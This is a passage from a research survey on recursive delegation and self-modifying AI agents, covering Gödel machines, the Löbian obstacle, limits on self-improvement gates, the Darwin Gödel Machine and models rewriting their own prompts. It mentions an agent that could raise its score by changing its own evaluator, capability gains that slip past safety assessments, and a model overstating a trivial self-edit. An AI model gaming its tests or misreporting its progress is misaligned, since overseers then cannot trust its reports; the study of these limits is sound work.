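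Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a small reproduction, found that each added level of recursion made DeepSeek v3.2 slower and less accurate at finding a number hidden in a long text. The plain model was right every time and took 3.6 seconds. An RLM of depth 1 scored 85% and took 89.3 seconds, and one of depth 2 scored 70% and took 344.5 seconds. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, the depth-2 system once replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Each condition had one run of 20 questions. On the labelling task, DeepSeek scored 0% alone and 42.1% at depth 1, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers and written them in the wrong format.

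None of these models had been trained to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to delegate, rewarding each copy for solving its own subtask. One test was a crafting game in which making an item can require making its ingredients first. After training on recipes four to six levels deep, the recursive agent solved 88% of recipes seven to nine levels deep, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same recipes.

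On the hard recipes that both agents solved, the recursive agent averaged 694 steps. If each step had a 2% chance of ruining the result, a run that long would almost never succeed, so errors must have been very rare or easy to recover from. The game's rules probably help, since an agent can't make an item without all its ingredients.

The recursive agent finished those recipes 2.5 times as fast as the single agent, despite taking more steps, because most of its helpers worked at the same time. On research questions where each search depends on the last, it raised the success rate from 24% to 40% but took 18 times as long on the questions both agents solved.

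A follow-up by two of the RLM researchers shows that training a model to delegate can improve its results. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained Qwen3.8-27B on examples of good delegation, mostly from artificial tasks. The resulting RLM-27B averaged 58.5 on eight long-text benchmarks, up from 46.1 before training, and used about half the tokens. It called helpers in 97% of runs, up from 43%.

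They then chained four tasks together, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. RLM-27B solved these tasks separately 97.5% of the time, which would give about 90% for four in a row. It solved all four in a single context only 55.2% of the time. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each solution lowered the rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. The 90% estimate is probably a little too high, because the team had picked tasks that the model was good at. Still, most of the failures in the single context seem to come from the accumulated text rather than the tasks themselves, and training the model to use fresh contexts recovered more than half of the loss.

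### Problems that may not split

The main objection to all these schemes is that some problems may not divide into small parts that can be judged separately. Suppose 30 helpers each summarise one chapter of a novel, and the root has to decide whether the ending makes sense. The helper with chapter 3 may leave out the detail that explains the ending, because nothing in chapter 3 shows that it matters. The root could query the helper again, but it would need some indication of what was missing.

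Some test results fit this worry. Alizadeh and colleagues found that recursion helped more with code and structured data than with long dialogues and documents. In *DAR* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 86.3% on questions about airline rules when prompted directly, but 12.5% as an RLM. The set-up, which allowed ten rounds and 50 helper calls, may partly explain such a large drop. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the score fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, but guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the small drop could greatly understate the harm to performance.

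Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting only has to help a little. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one, X can learn from the result and the next round can build on it. X may also learn to solve the problem without splitting it, because it is trained only on the answers. This argument is stronger for amplification than for a single run of an RLM, which depends on a good split. Even for amplification, the gain in each round has to exceed what X loses by imitating imperfectly.

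Yang, Srebro and Li prove that *any* computable problem can be split recursively so that each context holds the input plus a small amount of working text. Any computation can be broken into questions such as "What is in memory cell 40 after step 1,000?", whose answer depends on a few cells one step earlier. Even in a million-step computation, the step number takes only 20 binary digits. But the recursion may be as deep as the computation is long, and the same questions may come up repeatedly. With a 2% error rate per call, such a tree of calls would be useless. Each call may also need to see the entire input, so the theorem doesn't help with a novel that is too long for the model to read.

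Hiding the rest of the problem from a model can even help it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on the same recursive computations, letting some see everything written so far and others only the current subproblem. Given enough data, both kinds did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the models that saw everything failed, while the others stayed accurate. A model that sees everything can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier result that happened to equal the final answer in training. Hiding the rest helps only if the right answer to a subproblem follows from its description alone, and the objection is that this isn't true of problems like the novel.

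For Christiano's purposes, each part must also be safe to answer alone. A helper who translates one sentence of a letter perfectly may have no way to tell that the letter is a fraud. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to the approach, awarded $5,000 to a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion for points about how hard it is to learn *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept human correction, in small pieces.

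## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, code or successors

A recursive language model chooses what its copies work on, but every copy runs the same software. Some agents can also rewrite that software, so the output they feed back becomes part of the operator. The graphs and tables used so far assume that the operator stays the same from round to round.

If Llama's rewriting loop let the model replace its instruction as well as its sentence, the arrows between sentences would change whenever the instruction did. Including the instruction in the state makes the graph fixed again, as with alternating prompts.

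Something outside the state still has to carry out the instruction. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, writes this as

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

where s is everything in the machine's memory, including its program, Env is the environment and F is the fixed hardware. For today's agents, F usually includes the frozen model, the programming language and an outer loop that the agent can't edit. Like a growing transcript, this larger state almost never repeats, so researchers can't estimate its transition probabilities by counting.

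### Programs that contain their own description

An agent needs access to its own code to rewrite it. This sounds circular, because a program that contained its full description would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in this line of Python, which prints itself exactly:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template. The last instruction prints the template with a copy of the template inserted into it. Programs like this are called *quines*.

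Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes the trick general. Give every program a number, and let φₑ be the function that program e computes. Let f be any procedure that always halts and turns one program's number into another's. The theorem guarantees a program e for which

φₑ = φ_f(e)

so e and its transformed version give the same output for every input, or both run forever. If f turns e into a program that prints e, the fixed point is a quine. If f turns e into a program that does any other computation with the text of e, the fixed point is a program that does that computation with its own text.

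The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. If f is an automatic code improver, some program will still produce the same outputs after f rewrites it, although it might run faster.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code before changing it. They argue that sustained self-improvement needs this kind of access to one's own code, and that current language models have only part of it. They present this as a judgement about how models are built, since the theorem doesn't imply it.

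### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its aim is to maximise a utility u, normally the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The initial program p contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms describing the hardware, the program itself, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment. The machine works like this:

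1. The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs and propose a replacement program, *switchprog*.
2. It checks whether a proof ends in the *target theorem*: the utility of switching to switchprog at a stated time is higher than the utility of continuing to run p.
3. If it does, and there is enough time left, the machine runs switchprog, which may rewrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

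Continuing to run p includes continuing to search for rewrites. Suppose p earns 100 as it stands and a proposed rewrite would earn 110. If p would soon find another rewrite worth 130, continuing is worth nearly 130, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. If p would never find the better rewrite in its lifetime, continuing is worth only about 100, and the machine accepts the rewrite worth 110. The theorem therefore compares a rewrite with what p would go on to find. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense, though it may be far from the best possible program.

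Some proofs are short. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment rewards pressing a lever, but the machine's starting program first goes through a long set-up phase. It is easy to prove that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever.

Longer proofs could take far too long to find. The initial searcher can allot time to each proof-writing program according to its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the time. If it takes one second to write its proof, the search could take around 10²⁰ seconds, or three trillion years. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't affect Schmidhuber's result that the search has the best possible order of complexity. The machine could replace its slow searcher only after that searcher had found a proof.

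The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, however large. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that some environments make every target theorem unprovable.

### Trusting a successor that relies on the same proofs

An agent doesn't need to trust the reasoning of a program that just presses a lever, because the program doesn't search for proofs. The case is harder when the agent's successor will keep making decisions by proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines *tiling* as an agent creating similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a logical difficulty with tiling in 2013.

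Suppose Agent 1 takes an action only if proof system T proves it safe. It wants to build Agent 2, which follows the same rule on faster hardware. Agent 1 can't check each of Agent 2's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee. It knows that Agent 2 will take an action b only if T proves b safe. To conclude that Agent 2's actions really are safe, it has to prove, for every b:

If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

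This causes a problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, because Agent 1 also uses T. *Löb's theorem*, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it, states that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system proves it, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let b be "delete the only backup". If T proves the line above for this b, T also proves that deleting the only backup is safe. The general guarantee would let T prove every action safe, so its safety proofs would be worthless.

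Agent 1 could give Agent 2 a weaker proof system, because a strong system can prove that a suitable weaker one is reliable. But Agent 2 would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last.

One response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle when agents can refer to their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a formal notion of "assertibility" and lets the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

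Others doubt that the agent needs a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that Löb's theorem may not rule out self-trust in estimators that revise their conclusions when given new arguments.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* studies an agent that maximises expected value but can't perfectly predict which choices will be best later. The prediction error carries over into the final result without growing. But unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, the agent may still have a reason to change its own design.

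Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but an agent can still modify itself without it. An agent that relies on test scores doesn't need to prove the guarantee, although it can make mistakes that a sound proof would have prevented. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, one reader preferred to assume that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" that the agent can't rewrite. Most systems people have built have such a level.

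### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a *gate*, a program that receives the current agent p and a proposed replacement q and always halts with "accept" or "reject". In Song's terms, the gate is a safety envelope whose states are programs.

The gate is *sound* if it never accepts a replacement that isn't an improvement, and *complete* if it never rejects one that is. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both. They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program given the input 0 eventually halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the current agent always output 0, so that its score is 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decision implies:

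| Gate's decision on q | Output of q | Score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepted a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejected an improvement |

The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided one achievable score is higher than another. It also rules out a search procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list.

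Randomness doesn't help. If a randomized gate erred at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, another program could simulate every sequence of its coin tosses and take the likelier answer, which would give a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The gate must be fully automatic, so the theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person. The gate must also always halt and handle every possible program, including ones that run the gate. The true score must depend on behaviour with no time limit. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem from 1953. The result does not show how often a real coding agent would propose anything like q.

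A gate that decides which self-rewrites to accept is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine's more useful gate accepts only rewrites that the machine can prove are improvements. It is sound if the machine's axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements because a computer can list all the provable improvements but not all the real ones. Confirming that a rewrite is an improvement may require confirming that the old program scores 0 because it never halts, which no computer can do in general.

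Both guarantees become possible if the score has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. The gate can then run every proposal and compare the results. Program q no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit.

But the guarantees now apply only to the timed score, and Moser and colleagues show that this can move in the wrong direction. Here is their construction with six tasks:

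| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates and the true score halves, even without any attempt to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

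### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace proof with testing. They argue that proving a change is an improvement is impossible in practice, because even a change that seems obviously helpful may not be. A tool for running tests, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

The system starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It repeats these steps:

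1. The outer loop draws a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, producing a child.
4. The outer loop tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The archive keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

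The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications. These are the scores of the starting agent and the best agent found:

| Test | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
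| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from picking the highest of many noisy scores. The improvement from 14.2% to 30.7% is still large, and most of the gains carried over to other models or tasks. The exception is the last row. If that test used 200 tasks, as the main SWE-bench evaluations did, the difference is nine tasks and could easily be due to chance.

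The improvements were mostly practical. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text, whereas the original tool handled only whole files. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification mattered by having the original agent write every new agent. Scores rose at first but levelled off sooner than in the full system, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. A version that kept only the latest working agent also did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

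*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, 2025) reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on another subset of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues describe that system as hill-climbing. The two results aren't directly comparable, but like the comparisons of search policies, they leave it uncertain how much a large archive adds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a higher-scoring agent can produce worse descendants than a lower-scoring one. Suppose Agent A scores 50% and its descendants reach 51%, while Agent B scores 40% and its descendants reach 60%. Selecting by current score alone would favour A, although B leads to better agents. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by its *clade*, the agent together with its descendants.

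In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed. If the state is the whole archive, the system is an ordinary evolutionary search in which the stored programs also write the new ones. Other systems make more of the process editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent* can also change the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarise the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents but keeps the standard of success fixed within each stretch of the search. An agent that could change its evaluator freely could raise its score by making the test easier.

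### Models that edit their own prompt

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, without using a benchmark. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopt a draft or declare that it had finished. A model that adopted a draft also left a message for its successor, so the state included that message as well as the prompt.

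In "freedom" mode the model had no assigned goal. In "happiness" mode it had to make itself happier, and in "improvement" mode it had to make itself better by its own definition. Each model ran three times in each mode, usually for at most 20 rounds. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared it had finished:

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts rejected in all modes |
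|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and that the mode is secondary. The difference between the Claude models and the others is clear, but the mode mattered a great deal for the rest. The other four models stopped in 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs. (Grok's improvement runs ended at a limit on input length after 18 or 19 rounds, so Grok might have stopped later.)

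Among the runs that continued, Grok kept most of its prompt and made tiny additions. In one round, it added only the words "health literacy" and described the change as "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o kept its prompt at 200 to 300 words but replaced about 30% of the distinct words each round. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop.

Gemini's happiness runs resembled the near-cycles in paraphrasing. In one run, its outputs first described it as the Weaver, then replaced that identity with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry doesn't grow. The Resonator and the Prism appeared later, and versions of all four kept coming back every four or five rounds.

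In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet instead cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It found no loss of ability in its own tests and then stopped.

To check whether the adopted changes in improvement mode were real improvements, Stroganov had five of the models answer their own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model then judged the pair without knowing which was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same:

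| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 seems to have made itself worse, often because its long new prompts led to wordier answers. Most of Claude's wins came from its first change, and its six later changes had mixed results. Across all five models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

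GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret than Stroganov suggests. Its preference reversed in all 20 comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, so it may have been choosing by position. A judge that always prefers the first answer would find no difference between any two answers, however different they were. The second judge was also GPT-4o, only without the prompt, and could have had the same bias, so a different model would be a better check.

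The models don't seem to have accounted for noise either. Stroganov ran a keyword search on 631 explanations, test notes and stopping statements from improvement mode, read every match, and found no suggestion that a difference between two prompts could be due to chance. When a model runs only one conversation per test, a lucky reply can easily look like progress.

The prompts' language about values was fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no freedom prompt contained vocabulary of domination or deception. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four groups of value words that had appeared earlier. The count covers only the wording of the prompts, so a model could keep the word "honesty" in its prompt and still become less honest.

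### Do the gains have to level off?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when a self-revising agent runs out of improvements. Their main argument takes one line. If quality can't exceed 1, the expected gains η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

where V(z₀) is the quality of the first draft. An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain 0.6 in total. It could gain 0.05 per round for at most 12 rounds, so over an endless run the gains must shrink towards zero. This differs from the accuracy recursion for self-correction, which predicts a particular limit from two fixed rates. The new bound holds even if the rates or the operator change.

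According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, an agent's gains level off if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, but its quality rises without limit if the set grows enough to keep every gain above some fixed positive amount. They argue that the set must therefore grow for quality to rise without limit, but that growth alone isn't enough. If an agent invents a new tool every round but its gains halve each time, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075 and so on, its total gain never exceeds 0.6.

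The second case requires quality to rise without limit, so it can't happen under the first case's assumption that quality has a maximum of 1. For example, a coding agent can't solve more than 100% of a benchmark, however long it keeps rewriting its tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal might not have such a maximum.

With such a score, however, an agent can sometimes keep improving without expanding its set of possible changes. Suppose the only change it can make is to add the next digit of π to a file, and its score is the number of digits in the file. It gains one point every round. The set needs to grow only if there is a limit to the scores the agent can reach with a fixed set.

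The *frozen-weight ceiling* applies this argument to agents whose model never changes. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can increase what the agent can reach, and the second is that the model's weights set a maximum that no scaffold built by the model can exceed. The ceiling follows directly from the second assumption, which could fail in practice because a model with frozen weights might write a scaffold that trains another model or calls a stronger one.

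The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support for the first assumption. The evolved scaffold raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged. But these scores are success rates, and the original scaffold might have solved many of the same tasks with repeated attempts. The new scaffold may have found solutions more reliably without making any new ones reachable.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ran Claude models for up to four rounds on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real bugs. The average gain from each extra round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for the weaker Haiku 4.5. The loop stopped once a task passed, so solved tasks contributed zeros and only the harder ones remained, which could alone explain the falling gains.

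Real programming work showed a similar pattern. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted development at a company, each commit (a saved set of changes) usually changed less code than the one before. The same kind of decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People can learn new methods and write new tools, so shrinking edits don't show that an agent can make only a fixed set of changes or is near its limit. They may show only that most editing starts with large changes and ends with small ones.

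Companies' safety frameworks largely schedule new assessments around training, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, so a scaffold that changes between assessments could add abilities that nobody checks. This is a reason to track scaffold changes even if an agent's capabilities have a ceiling, because the agent could become much more capable before reaching it.

Researchers have proposed, but not run, an experiment to settle whether scaffolds let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. It would give one fixed model four scaffolds in turn: no tools, running tests, running tests and searching code, and writing tools that it can keep for later rounds. Every task would run for every round, even after the agent passed it. The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

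If better scaffolds only make success more frequent, that share should level off at the same value for all four. If they make new solutions reachable, it should level off at a higher value, and with the last scaffold it might keep rising during a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive could provide a first test that takes less work, since it already contains many scaffolds for the same model. Running the first and best agents many times on the tasks that the first one failed would show how many of those tasks the first agent could not solve even with repeated attempts.
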